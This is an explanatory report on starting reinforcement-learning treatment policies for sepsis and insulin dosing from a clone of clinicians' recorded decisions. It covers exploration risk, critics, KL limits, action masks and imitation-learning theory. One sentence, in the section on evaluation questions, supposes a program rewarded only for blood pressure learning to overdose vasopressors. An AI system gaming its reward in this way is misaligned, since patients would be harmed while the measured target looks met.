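# Supervised pretraining on clinician data as a safer start for reinforcement learning in medicine

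## Learning treatments by trial and error, and why a random start endangers patients

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and favouring those that led to good results. It has produced programs that beat champions at board games and video games. Medical treatment also involves a series of decisions, in which a doctor chooses a treatment, sees how the patient changes, and chooses again. But a program that starts with no knowledge learns that an action is bad by trying it, which in a hospital would mean trying it on a patient. One proposed remedy is to train the program first to imitate clinicians, using the records of past patients, and only then let it learn from the results of its own actions.

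### Sepsis dosing as a decision problem

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection injures its own organs. Sepsis plays a part in about one death in five worldwide, according to *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024), which presents a simulator of its treatment. Blood pressure often falls, and intensive-care doctors raise it mainly with intravenous fluids, which fill the blood vessels, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow them. Too little of either can starve the organs of blood, and too much is also harmful. The right doses change with the patient's condition, so the doctor has to choose them again every few hours.

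Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, framed sepsis treatment as a reinforcement learning problem in a way that much later research has kept. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. The *state* in each block is one of 750 patient types, which a clustering algorithm assigns from 48 variables such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor, each at one of five levels, which makes 25 combinations. The lowest level is zero, and the highest is more than 530 mL of fluid in four hours, or more than 0.45 micrograms of norepinephrine (or its equivalent) per kilogram per minute. The *reward* comes once, at the end, and is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

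A *policy* is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The usual notation is π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the recorded data, which here means whatever the doctors did. To improve on it, a program needs some estimate of what a dose leads to later, and many methods learn one in the form of a *critic*, or Q-function:

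Q(s, a) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow action a in state s if the policy chooses every later action. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count slightly less. Komorowski and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a death 18 steps ahead still counts for about 83 of its 100 points.

The learning algorithm corrects the critic a little after each step. In Q-learning, a classic method that Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set out, the correction is:

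Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over every action a′ available in that state, and α sets the size of the correction. The value of a dose now is the immediate reward plus the value of the best dose at the next step.

### Exploration, and what an untrained network does

A program that always gave the dose with the highest estimated value would never correct wrong estimates for the other doses. So it has to explore, which means sometimes choosing another action to learn its effects. The simplest scheme is epsilon-greedy selection, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as taking the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. Even with ε at 0.1, a patient whose dose is chosen 18 times (once every four hours for 72 hours) has a 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, chance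 of getting at least one dose from the random draw.

Other methods have no separate step for random exploration. The policy gives each dose a probability and the program samples from those probabilities, so it picks a dose at 0.6 about six times in ten and a dose at 0.01 about once in a hundred. Good results raise a dose's probability, and exploration fades as the policy settles. Thompson sampling, one of the methods reviewed in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. These methods explore more sensibly as knowledge builds up, but at the very start there is none to draw on.

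A neural network's behavior before training depends on how engineers set its initial weights. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) examined the first actions of several standard algorithms and found that those of soft actor-critic, a popular method that samples its actions, were spread almost uniformly over the permitted range. For another algorithm, it tested deliberately filling the program's memory with 10,000 uniformly random actions so that learning would depend less on the initial weights. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a study that trained more than 250,000 agents, recommends initial actions that do not depend on the observation, because training then goes faster. This is good advice for a simulated robot, but in a hospital it would mean that the first doses did not depend on whether the patient was in shock.

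In the sepsis problem, choosing uniformly at random gives each of the 25 treatment combinations a probability of 4%. Twenty of them include a vasopressor, so patients would be on one 80% of the time, and at the highest level 20% of the time. In the 79,073 intensive-care stays that Komorowski and colleagues used for testing, patients were on a vasopressor 17% of the time. Because each random choice is independent of the last, the vasopressor level would also change at four steps out of five. Choudhary and colleagues note that vasopressor doses should change gradually, since abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm.

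In the ICU-Sepsis simulator, a policy that picks doses at random keeps 78% of patients alive, the same share as the doctors' estimated policy, but this doesn't show that a random start is safe. When doctors had given a dose fewer than about 20 times in some state, Choudhary and colleagues had too little data to estimate its effect, so their simulator substitutes the average effect of the doses doctors gave more often. The result shows that choosing at random among treatments doctors commonly used is fairly harmless. The simulator has no information about *unsupported actions*, which rarely or never appear in similar recorded states, and a random start on a real ward would reach those actions.

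### Why trial and error costs more at the bedside

Gazi and colleagues describe a program that defeated champion human drivers at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its makers trained it entirely in simulation, where a crash hurt no one and it could immediately race again. A program that learned by trying doses on patients could stop someone's heart, and it couldn't undo the harm by starting over.

The feedback is also poor. After as many as 18 decisions, the policy learns only whether the patient was alive at 90 days. That result doesn't show which decisions mattered or what the right dose would have been. A policy that began treating patients today would treat three months' worth of them before the first complete outcome came in.

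Learning by trial and error also takes many patients. Choudhary and colleagues ran five common algorithms in their simulator and counted how many simulated patients each needed before its results settled. The counts ranged from about 105,000 to 387,000, and the quickest algorithm settled on a policy barely better than random. The data behind the simulator cover only about 17,000 real patients, from a hospital database that took more than a decade to fill. In medicine, early patients matter as much as later ones, but mathematical guarantees for these algorithms usually concern total reward over a long run. Gazi and colleagues point out that an algorithm with such a guarantee can still perform very badly early on, when data are scarce.

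Doctors may also ethically randomise treatment only when there is *equipoise*, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which option is better. There is a fair amount of equipoise about sepsis dosing. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, based on low-certainty evidence, and then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low, based on very low-certainty evidence. After the initial fluids, they accept either a liberal or a restrictive approach. The review *Sepsis* reports that two large trials, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, found no significant difference in mortality between restricted fluids and the comparison strategy. The protocol of another trial, *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, attributes the variation in emergency doctors' practice to a lack of robust data.

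A trial can reasonably assign some patients to more fluid and others to earlier vasopressors. It cannot assign all 25 combinations in all 750 states, because most of those pairings are not in doubt. For example, a patient with normal blood pressure should not get the top vasopressor dose. Consent limits exploration further. A patient, or a relative if the patient is too ill, agrees to treatments that a protocol describes, and a policy that changes as it learns is hard to describe in advance. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, conclude that exploring potentially harmful actions on patients is unjustifiable outside a formal trial. Programs already explore on people where a bad action does little harm, for instance in choosing when a phone should suggest a walk.

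### Imitating, learning offline and refining online

Hospitals keep many records of past treatment decisions, and a program can learn from them without treating anyone. It can do so in two distinct ways, which people often confuse with each other and with the learning that comes afterwards. For example, the records might include a patient who was in shock, received a moderate amount of fluid and no vasopressor, and died.

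*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning, the same technique used to teach a program to label photographs. The state is the input, the doctor's dose is the label, and training adjusts the policy to make the recorded doses as probable as possible, usually by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over all the records. Training doesn't use the reward, so it makes "moderate fluid, no vasopressor" more probable in that state even though the patient died, just as it would have if the patient had gone home. In this report, a *supervised start* means beginning reinforcement learning from a cloned policy instead of a random one.

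*Offline reinforcement learning* uses the same fixed records, along with the outcomes, to look for a policy that would have done better. Here the death counts against the dose, and the policy may shift towards another dose with a higher estimated value. This is dangerous because the Q-learning formula takes the maximum over all 25 doses, including unsupported ones, for which the critic's estimate is close to a guess. If the highest estimate is one of these guesses and is too high, the error spreads into the values of earlier states. Riachi and colleagues cite work showing that such overestimates appear even when the records come from a perfect policy. Newer methods lower the estimates for unsupported actions, but Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* that if most of the recorded treatment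 was mediocre, a heavy penalty on everything else can make the policy too conservative. This report uses *over-caution* to mean that a policy stays so close to past practice, or avoids uncertain actions so strongly, that it misses better treatments.

*Online refinement* is further learning from the results of the policy's own actions. For example, the program might try early vasopressors on later patients like ours and see who survives. Researchers call pretraining on fixed data followed by online refinement *offline-to-online reinforcement learning*. Refinement can show what an unsupported dose does, which analyzing the old records cannot, but a real or simulated patient has to receive that dose.

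### What a clinician's label records

A cloned policy can be no better than its labels, which record the treatment a doctor gave even when another would have been better. Nambiar and colleagues list ordinary reasons why this happens: the patient's preferences, poor communication, shortage of time or resources, a doctor's inexperience, and conflicting trial evidence. Sometimes the doctor was pursuing a different outcome from the one the program optimises. Komorowski and colleagues removed patients whose treatment had been withdrawn as futile, because a doctor who stops vasopressors in a dying patient is not attempting a cure, but a program would treat the decision as if it were.

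The label may also not match the treatment the patient received. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that an entry can record an order and not its delivery. In the sepsis data, the label is the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in four hours, so a brief spike can get the same label as a steady infusion. Dividing time into blocks can also reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Frost and colleagues studied intensive-care records in which a glucose reading led to a change in insulin. Researchers commonly pair each action with the measurements from the previous block, so if the reading and the response fall in the same block, the reading appears to be a result of the insulin change. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs. A policy cloned from such data learns to respond to the wrong measurement.

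*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known advice on reading this kind of research, and it lists three questions to ask of any study. The first is whether the program had access to every variable that influenced the doctors. Very sick patients may get fluids earlier and still do worse, and a program without data on how sick they were may treat early fluids as a cause of death. Missing variables matter more for offline reinforcement learning than for cloning, because cloning doesn't estimate the effects of treatments, though a clone that lacks a variable will also copy the doctors badly.

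*Off-policy evaluation* estimates from old records how a new policy would have performed. Most versions give weight to the patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, and the number of such patients falls quickly as decisions add up. If the doctors and the policy agree on 80% of decisions, they agree on all 18 decisions in a sequence for only 0.8¹⁸ of patients, or about 2%. Gottesman and colleagues report a real case in which a cohort of 3,855 sepsis patients shrank to an effective sample of a few dozen. They infer that records are better suited to refining existing practice than to discovering new treatments. This is a good reason to start near what clinicians do, but it also means that a policy can move only so far from their practice before the old records can no longer be used to evaluate it.

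Their last question is whether the policy will behave as intended on future patients. A program rewarded only for blood pressure could learn to overdose patients on vasopressors, and a policy that works in one hospital may fail in another, or in the same hospital a year later. Few studies have tested this. Of 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three evaluated the policy in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and 45 used only historical records.

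### Four meanings of "online"

A claim that a medical system "learned online" can describe four situations, and the danger to patients differs enormously among them.

A policy can explore freely in a simulator because no real patient receives the doses it tries. But it also learns the simulator's errors, which can harm real patients when it later doses them.

In silent running, the program reads live data from the ward and computes a dose that nobody sees, while clinicians treat the patient as usual. This shows whether the data feed works and how often the program's doses differ from the clinicians'. It does not show what effect the program's doses would have had, because no patient receives them. The new data still come from the behaviour policy, so silent running is not online refinement in the sense used here.

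When a program recommends doses that a clinician may refuse, some of those doses still reach patients. Zhao observes that treatment then follows a joint policy of human and machine, since clinicians accept some suggestions, alter others and ignore the rest. Refusing a strange dose protects the patient but gives the program no evidence about that dose. The learning algorithm has to record the dose the patient received, not the one it suggested, or it will attribute the outcome to the wrong treatment. The human check is also imperfect, because people can come to trust a machine's advice too readily.

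When a program controls treatment autonomously, as in an insulin pump, each exploratory dose reaches the patient unless something blocks it. Zhao argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence should be required. Zhao also argues that a large negative reward is not enough to prevent a forbidden dose, because an optimiser can accept the penalty in exchange for gains elsewhere. A hard limit on the dose rules out that trade.

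## How supervised pretraining changes what the policy tries on patients

After supervised pretraining, most of the policy's first doses are ones some doctor would have given. How long this lasts depends on how the policy changes once it starts learning from its own results. The usual procedure is to turn the records into state-action pairs, train a policy to imitate the clinicians, check its probabilities, fit a critic to it, and then begin online updates with a limit on how much the policy can change.

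### From patient records to a cloned policy

Each training example pairs a state with the dose the clinician chose next. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, built such pairs from 11,482 sepsis patients, using the same four-hour blocks and 25 dose combinations as Komorowski and colleagues. A single blood pressure reading doesn't show whether a patient is getting better or worse, so they added parts of the patient's history to the latest measurements. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, included history by joining the three previous blocks to the current one.

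Dividing the record into blocks loses information that a clone needs. Frost and colleagues found that averaging within a block hides many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merges separate insulin decisions into one. A clone can't learn how doctors respond to dangerously low glucose if averaging has removed those episodes from the data. Of the 50 studies Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used data resampled this way.

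The network computes a score z for each of the 25 doses, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over all N pairs:

L_BC(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a_i | s_i)

A pair adds 0.69 to the sum if the clone gave the recorded dose a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave that dose 0.01. The loss is therefore much larger when the clone nearly rules out something a doctor did. But it does not depend on how the clone divides the remaining probability among other doses. When the doctor gave a moderate dose, the loss is the same whether the clone's second choice is a slightly larger dose or a lethal one.

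When the dose is a continuous number, such as units of insulin, engineers usually minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded doses. The policy then adds random variation around its prediction. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) used a software library's default setting for the width of that variation. This is fine for the paper's simulated robots, but for a drug, a default setting rather than the variation among doctors would determine how widely the policy explored at first.

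A network trained for too long memorises individual patients, so engineers hold some data back and stop training when the loss on that data no longer falls. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which holds back 20% of the pairs, trains for up to 200 passes through the rest, and stops after five passes without improvement. In medicine the data should be split by patient, as in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025), because blocks from the same stay resemble each other and would make the test too easy if they appeared on both sides of the split.

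### Checking the clone's probabilities

A clone can predict the most common dose well and still be wrong about the rare ones. The clone is *calibrated* if doctors give a dose about 10% of the time when the clone assigns it a 10% probability. Calibration matters more here than in ordinary prediction because the online policy will draw real doses from these probabilities.

Raghu and colleagues tested the calibration of models trained to imitate doctors' sepsis treatment. Because a doctor's true probability of choosing each dose is unknown, they estimated it for each test patient from the doses given to physiologically similar patients in held-out data. They compared these estimates with the models' predictions using total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any set of doses. For a neural network, the average distance was 0.21 among the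 least ill patients and 0.43 among the most severely ill, for whom there were fewer data. For a simpler model, which copies the mix of doses given to the most similar past patients, the distances were 0.13 and 0.20. The comparison may favor the simpler model, since the estimates also came from similar patients. Still, a distance of 0.43 is very large, and it occurs in the patients least able to tolerate a dosing error.

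Matsson and colleagues report much smaller errors for sepsis, about half a percentage point, using decision trees and a recurrent neural network. But they average the error over all 25 doses, most of which have probabilities near zero in any one state. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters for a dose that doctors give 40% of the time, but it is five times the probability of a dose they give 0.1% of the time.

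More careful checking is of limited help because rare doses appear in few records. To be 95% confident that doctors give a particular dose to a certain kind of patient less than 0.5% of the time, an analyst needs about 600 records of such patients, none of which show that dose.

### What changes at the first decisions

An invented example shows the size of the benefit. Suppose that 5 of the 25 dose combinations are dangerous for a patient, and that the policy makes ten decisions. If p is the probability of a dangerous dose at each decision, the chance of at least one in ten is:

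1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Suppose five of the 25 possible dose combinations are dangerous and the policy makes ten independent choices per patient. A uniform random policy picks a dangerous combination with probability 0.20 each time, so 89% of patients receive at least one. If a policy cloned from clinician data gives the five dangerous combinations a total probability of 0.005, 4.9% of patients do.

The formula assumes that decisions are independent and equally risky. In practice, decisions are related because a patient may stay in a similar state for hours, and their risk varies because a bad dose can push the patient into a state the clone has rarely seen. Dependence alone can't make the clone's figure much worse. If the risk per decision averages 0.005, the chance of at least one dangerous dose in ten decisions is at most 10 × 0.005, or 5%, however the decisions are related. The greater danger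 is that the average risk rises because the patient reaches an unfamiliar state or learning changes the policy.

The clone also concentrates exploration near accepted care. It repeatedly compares the doses that doctors commonly use, but tries a dose with a probability of 0.001 only about once in every thousand visits to a given state. This is desirable if the dose is dangerous, but if it is a good treatment that doctors have neglected, the policy will take a very long time to learn that. Cloning can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't use patient outcomes. Gazi and colleagues warn that starting from records that cover only some states and actions can make early behaviour overly cautious.

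A pretrained policy also needs fewer interactions to become good, because it starts with basic competence. Kernbach and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on 15 simulated robot tasks with and without pretraining. Without it, the algorithm reached the target score within a million steps in only six tasks. In those six, cloning the policy first reduced the steps needed by 69.0% on average, and pretraining a critic as well reduced them by 86.1%. Gazi and colleagues point out that most evidence for such reductions comes from simulated robots. Needing fewer interactions also doesn't guarantee less harm, because a policy that learned from a third as many patients could still injure more of them if it took larger risks with each one.

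### Why good starting weights soon stop protecting

The clone exists only as a set of network weights, and online learning changes those weights. In a typical method, a network called the *actor* holds the policy, and the algorithm updates it after each sampled dose:

θ ← θ + α A(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

The *advantage* A(s, a) is how much better the dose seems than the policy's average in that state, and α sets the size of the step. The update makes the dose more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The formula has no term for the doctors' choices, so if the critic wrongly rates the dangerous doses as better than average, repeated updates will make them more probable, whatever policy the network started with.

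In the invented example, raising the scores of the five dangerous combinations by 3.9 brings their total probability from 0.005 back to 0.20, the level of the random policy. The damage can also spread between patients because the network uses the same weights for every state. An update after treating one patient may change the doses for a kind of patient who hasn't appeared since online learning began.

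The risk is greatest when a good actor starts with an untrained critic, whose estimates are essentially random. A policy that always takes the dose with the highest estimated value would ignore the clone, and in the example it would have a one in five chance of choosing a dangerous dose. An actor that outputs a continuous dose shifts it in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate, and at first that direction is arbitrary. An actor that samples from 25 doses usually gets worse more slowly. If the random critic happens to give the usual correct dose a low value, the updates shift probability from it to the other doses, including the dangerous ones. When Kernbach and colleagues pretrained only the actor, performance fell below the expert's level in some robot tasks.

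### Fitting a critic to the clone

The remedy is to freeze the clone, written π₀, and train a critic to evaluate it before any update to the actor. One way is to minimise this error over the old records:

L(w) = average of [ Q_w(s, a) − ( r + γ Σ π₀(a′ | s′) Q_w(s′, a′) ) ]²

Here w stands for the critic's weights, and the sum is over every dose a′ in the next state. The formula averages the estimated values of those doses, weighted by the clone's probabilities, whereas Q-learning would use only the highest estimate. A large overestimate for a dose that the clone almost never gives therefore has little effect on the values of earlier states.

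*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of this to the old data, so it requires no new interaction, and uses separate critics for reward and safety costs. Kernbach and colleagues instead run the clone and fit the critic to the results it gets. *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (2026) also trains the critic on the frozen actor's choices before letting the actor change. Running the clone is easy in a simulator, but on a ward it would mean letting the clone treat patients for a while without improving.

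Skipping this step and training the critic on the doctors' results would make it overestimate how well the clone performs, because the clone lacks some of what the doctors knew. The wind-farm work trains its critic this way, on the results of its expert controller. Kernbach and colleagues object that a clone only approximates the expert, so its results may differ. The clone's missing knowledge makes this objection stronger in medicine.

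Even a critic fitted in this way can overrate actions that the data doesn't support. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes this danger of learning from fixed data. Chen and colleagues found that their critics tended to be overoptimistic about actions outside the data, and they considered this useful because it encouraged exploration. That may be right for their simulated tasks, but in a hospital it would steer exploration towards the doses with the least evidence.

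Researchers disagree about whether to keep a critic from offline training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, argue that a critic trained for a long time on mediocre data keeps its low estimates after the policy improves. They train only a clone, then add a new critic and warm it up on the old data for 0.5% of the total training steps. Robots generally did better when the new critic could influence the actor during the warm-up, although the researchers had worried that this might damage the actor. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, found that neither a warm-up period nor a penalty on changes in the critic reliably prevented an early collapse, so they restrict the actor instead. Their result is more relevant to patients because they measured the early drop directly, but both teams tested only simulated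 robots.

### What a KL penalty permits

The *KL divergence* measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the clone's in a given state:

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a | s) log [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ]

It is zero when the two policies are the same, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A KL penalty subtracts it from the value that the actor tries to maximise:

J(π) = E[ Q(s, a) ] − β E[ KL(π, π₀) ]

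The E stands for an average over the states that the policy meets and, in the first term, the doses it gives there. The number β sets the price of moving away. If the policy could take any form, the best solution in each state would be:

π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) exp( Q(s, a) / β ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. So the refined policy starts from the clone's odds between two doses and multiplies them by an amount that depends on how much better the critic rates one than the other. Suppose survival is worth +100 and death −100, as in the sepsis problem, and β is 10. If the critic rates one dose 20 points above another, its odds against that dose rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A dose to which the clone gives a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, but one at 0.001 can grow.

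Cho and colleagues start with a high β and lower it in a straight line to zero:

β_t = β₀ × max(1 − t/T, 0)

A fixed β prevented early collapse but could limit how good the policy eventually became, so the penalty is lowered during training. After T steps it is gone, and nothing in the actor's objective holds the policy near its starting point. A hospital would find it hard to defend a schedule based only on the number of steps, because it loosens the limit even if the critic has learned nothing about the riskier doses.

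Engineers can also set a hard limit on the KL divergence, which sounds safer. Take the invented example again, and suppose the limit in that state is 0.005 nats. The most that the probability p of a dangerous dose can rise to is given by:

p log(p / 0.005) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p) / 0.995 ) = 0.005

The solution is about 0.0135. Under the same independence assumption as before, 12.7% of patients would receive a dangerous dose within ten decisions, up from 4.9%. The risk nearly triples under a limit that looks very strict because the formula weights each change by the dose's new probability, so changes to rare doses count very little toward the limit.

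The limit may be looser still, because algorithms often apply it to the average over many states. If there were 100 equally common states and the policy changed in only one of them, an average of 0.005 nats would allow 0.5 nats in that state, and the probability of a dangerous dose there could reach about 0.18. Some algorithms also measure the change from the policy's previous version rather than from the original clone. Three updates of 0.005 nats each could raise the risk per decision from 0.005 to 0.0135, then 0.027, then 0.044.

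The clone is also only an approximation of the doctors. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy can be very close to a clone, and the clone very close to the people it copies, while the policy is infinitely far from those people. This happens in the dosing example if the doctors never give the five dangerous combinations and the clone copies them perfectly except for putting a total probability of 0.005 on those combinations. The divergence of the doctors from the clone is then about 0.005 nats, and the refined policy is also within 0.005 nats of the clone. But the divergence of the refined policy from the doctors is infinite, because it sometimes gives combinations that they never give.

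Cohen and colleagues argue that this problem has a more general cause than the formula. In unfamiliar situations, a sensible imitator has to leave some probability on actions the experts would never take, because it lacks the data to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then find those actions and make them more likely. Their proofs concern an idealised imitator and their experiment used a language model, but the argument also applies to dosing, because severely ill patients are often unlike anyone in the records.

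### Keeping the imitation loss during refinement

Another way to hold the policy near the doctors is to keep the cloning loss in the objective throughout training:

J(θ) = (1 − ε) J_RL(θ) − ε L_BC(θ)

Here J_RL is the expected reward and ε is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the ε in epsilon-greedy exploration. At ε = 1 the objective is pure cloning, and at ε = 0 it is ordinary reinforcement learning. Yu, Ren and Dong (2020) used this form for intensive care in *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*.

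The imitation loss and the KL penalty constrain the policy on different patients. *Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems* (2025) calculates the imitation loss only on the expert's data and the reward term only on new experience. The imitation loss therefore pulls the policy toward what doctors did in recorded states, and affects other states only through the shared weights. Cho and colleagues calculate their KL penalty in the states the current policy visits. Their penalty therefore covers new kinds of patients, but the cloned policy's predictions for those patients are guesses.

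The imitation loss also does little to stop rare dangerous doses. If doctors never give the five dangerous combinations, raising their total probability from 0.005 to 0.0135 adds only about 0.009 to the loss, provided the other doses keep their proportions. Abandoning a common treatment often adds much more. If doctors give a dose 30% of the time and the policy cuts it from 30% to 1%, that change alone adds about 1.0. The loss therefore mostly prevents the policy from abandoning ordinary care, even when new results show that the ordinary treatment is inferior, so a large fixed ε can lead directly to over-caution.

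### Forbidden doses and fallback rules

An *action mask* is a list of doses that the policy may not give in the current state. Before the softmax, the program replaces the score of each forbidden dose with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, which makes its probability practically zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions. Forbidding one lowers its probability from 0.25 to 0 and raises each of the others to 0.33. A mask that correctly listed the five dangerous combinations in the invented example would reduce the risk to zero, whatever the critic estimated.

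Huang and Ontañón also prove that updates made with a mask still follow a valid gradient for the masked policy. But the gradient for a forbidden action is zero, as *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) also shows, so the network never learns that the action is bad. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from trained agents in a strategy game, the average score on the largest map fell from 40 to 17, and the agents made about 150 invalid choices in a game of at most 200 steps. A hospital would therefore have to keep the mask on for as long as it used the policy.

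Penalising forbidden actions through the reward worked far worse in the same game. Agents trained this way scored at most 0.5 on the largest map. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) attributes such failures to mixing a definite fact, that an action is forbidden, with a noisy reward. A simpler objection in medicine is that the policy has to give a patient the forbidden dose to receive the penalty.

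The difficulty with a mask is knowing what to put in it. It can come from clinical rules, such as the maximum doses and drug conflicts that Qin and colleagues check before each action. It can also come from the records. Qin and colleagues allow a treatment only if a model of past practice gives it at least some minimum probability τ:

allowed doses in state s = { a : π₀(a | s) ≥ τ }

Matsson and colleagues keep the k most common treatments in each state and rescale their probabilities to add up to one.

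If the five dangerous combinations in the example had a probability of 0.001 each, a threshold of 0.01 would remove them all. It would also remove the right treatment for a complication that affects one such patient in 200, and it would keep any harmful treatment that doctors gave often. Since a mask from the records blocks only unusual treatments, it makes sense to add clinical rules that block treatments known to be harmful. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) does something similar for sepsis. It blocks treatments that the data barely cover, and it requires blood oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. Those two requirements apply to the patient's condition rather than the dose, so how well the policy can meet them depends on how well it predicts a dose's effects.

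When a mask or rule blocks a dose, the patient may still need treatment, so the system needs a fallback. Qin and colleagues switch to a conservative treatment, and they ask an expert when oxygen is critically low or when five critics disagree. They measure disagreement as the spread of the critics' estimates relative to the average, and they tested the method on synthetic patients. Disagreement is a useful warning, but critics trained on the same records can agree and all be wrong.

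Some theory supports letting the policy ask for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that if an imitator can consult the person it copies, events that would be extremely unlikely with that person in control stay unlikely with the imitator in control. Cohen and colleagues propose using such an imitator as a safer reference for the KL penalty, though they acknowledge that the exact version is impossible to compute. On a ward, the imitator would also need a clinician who could answer before the next dose was due.

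Insulin dosing shows how detailed a fallback rule has to be. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program called a shield checks each action against the patient's glucose. Below a rescue threshold, it blocks all insulin and gives carbohydrate, for example 15 grams. At 80 mg/dL or above, it predicts the effects of different actions and penalises those it forecasts will cause trouble. Between the rescue threshold and 80, it makes no forecasts and lets the policy's dose through, because small forecasting errors in that range led to repeated, needless corrections. The policy is therefore unguarded as glucose approaches a dangerous low. If online learning has made it more aggressive than the clinicians it copied, the shield won't intervene until glucose falls below the rescue threshold.

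## What theory proves about starting from expert behaviour

Masks and shields protect patients only from dangers that someone foresaw. Theorists have looked for more general results about learning that starts from expert behaviour, but each result depends on assumptions that a hospital may not meet.

### How a clone's errors add up

A clone's error rate on held-out records can underestimate its mistakes with new patients, because the records contain only the states that the doctors' own treatment led to. Suppose a clone disagrees with the doctors at 1% of the decisions in those records and makes 20 decisions for each new patient, which is a little over three days of four-hourly dosing. It would average 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 mistakes per patient if its error rate stayed at 1%. However, one wrong dose can put a patient in a state that few recorded patients were ever in, where the error rate may be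 far above 1%.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound in this way. Let each decision cost the patient between 0 and 1 points, let T be the number of decisions, and let e be the clone's average error rate in the expert's states. Then:

expected cost of the clone ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²e

With 20 decisions (T = 20) and an average error rate of 1% (e = 0.01), a clone can lose up to 4 more points than the expert, out of a possible 20. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach this limit. For example, a clone could average 1% by making errors in 20% of first decisions and none afterwards. If a wrong first dose ruins the whole stay, a fifth of patients lose all 20 points, which averages 4 points per patient.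 In a milder example that they cite, each prediction takes the previous output as its input, and their formula gives about 1.9 mistakes in 20 steps, roughly nine times the 0.2 expected from multiplying 20 by 1%. Hospitals should therefore check a clone's error rate separately for early and late decisions, because a low average can hide frequent early errors.

The loss also depends on whether the patient can recover. Ross and colleagues define u as the most points that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra loss is then at most uTe, where e is now the error rate in the states that the clone itself reaches. If e is still 0.01 and u is 1, the extra loss is at most 0.2 points. If u is 20, the limit is 4 points again. u is probably small for a little too much fluid in a stable patient, but it would not be small for several hours of untreated shock.

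Lowering the clone's error rate in the states it reaches requires training it in those states. Ross and colleagues do this with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The clone acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the original data, trains a new clone on all of it, and repeats. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of about uTe, where e is the lowest average error that any single policy could have achieved in the states visited. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round.

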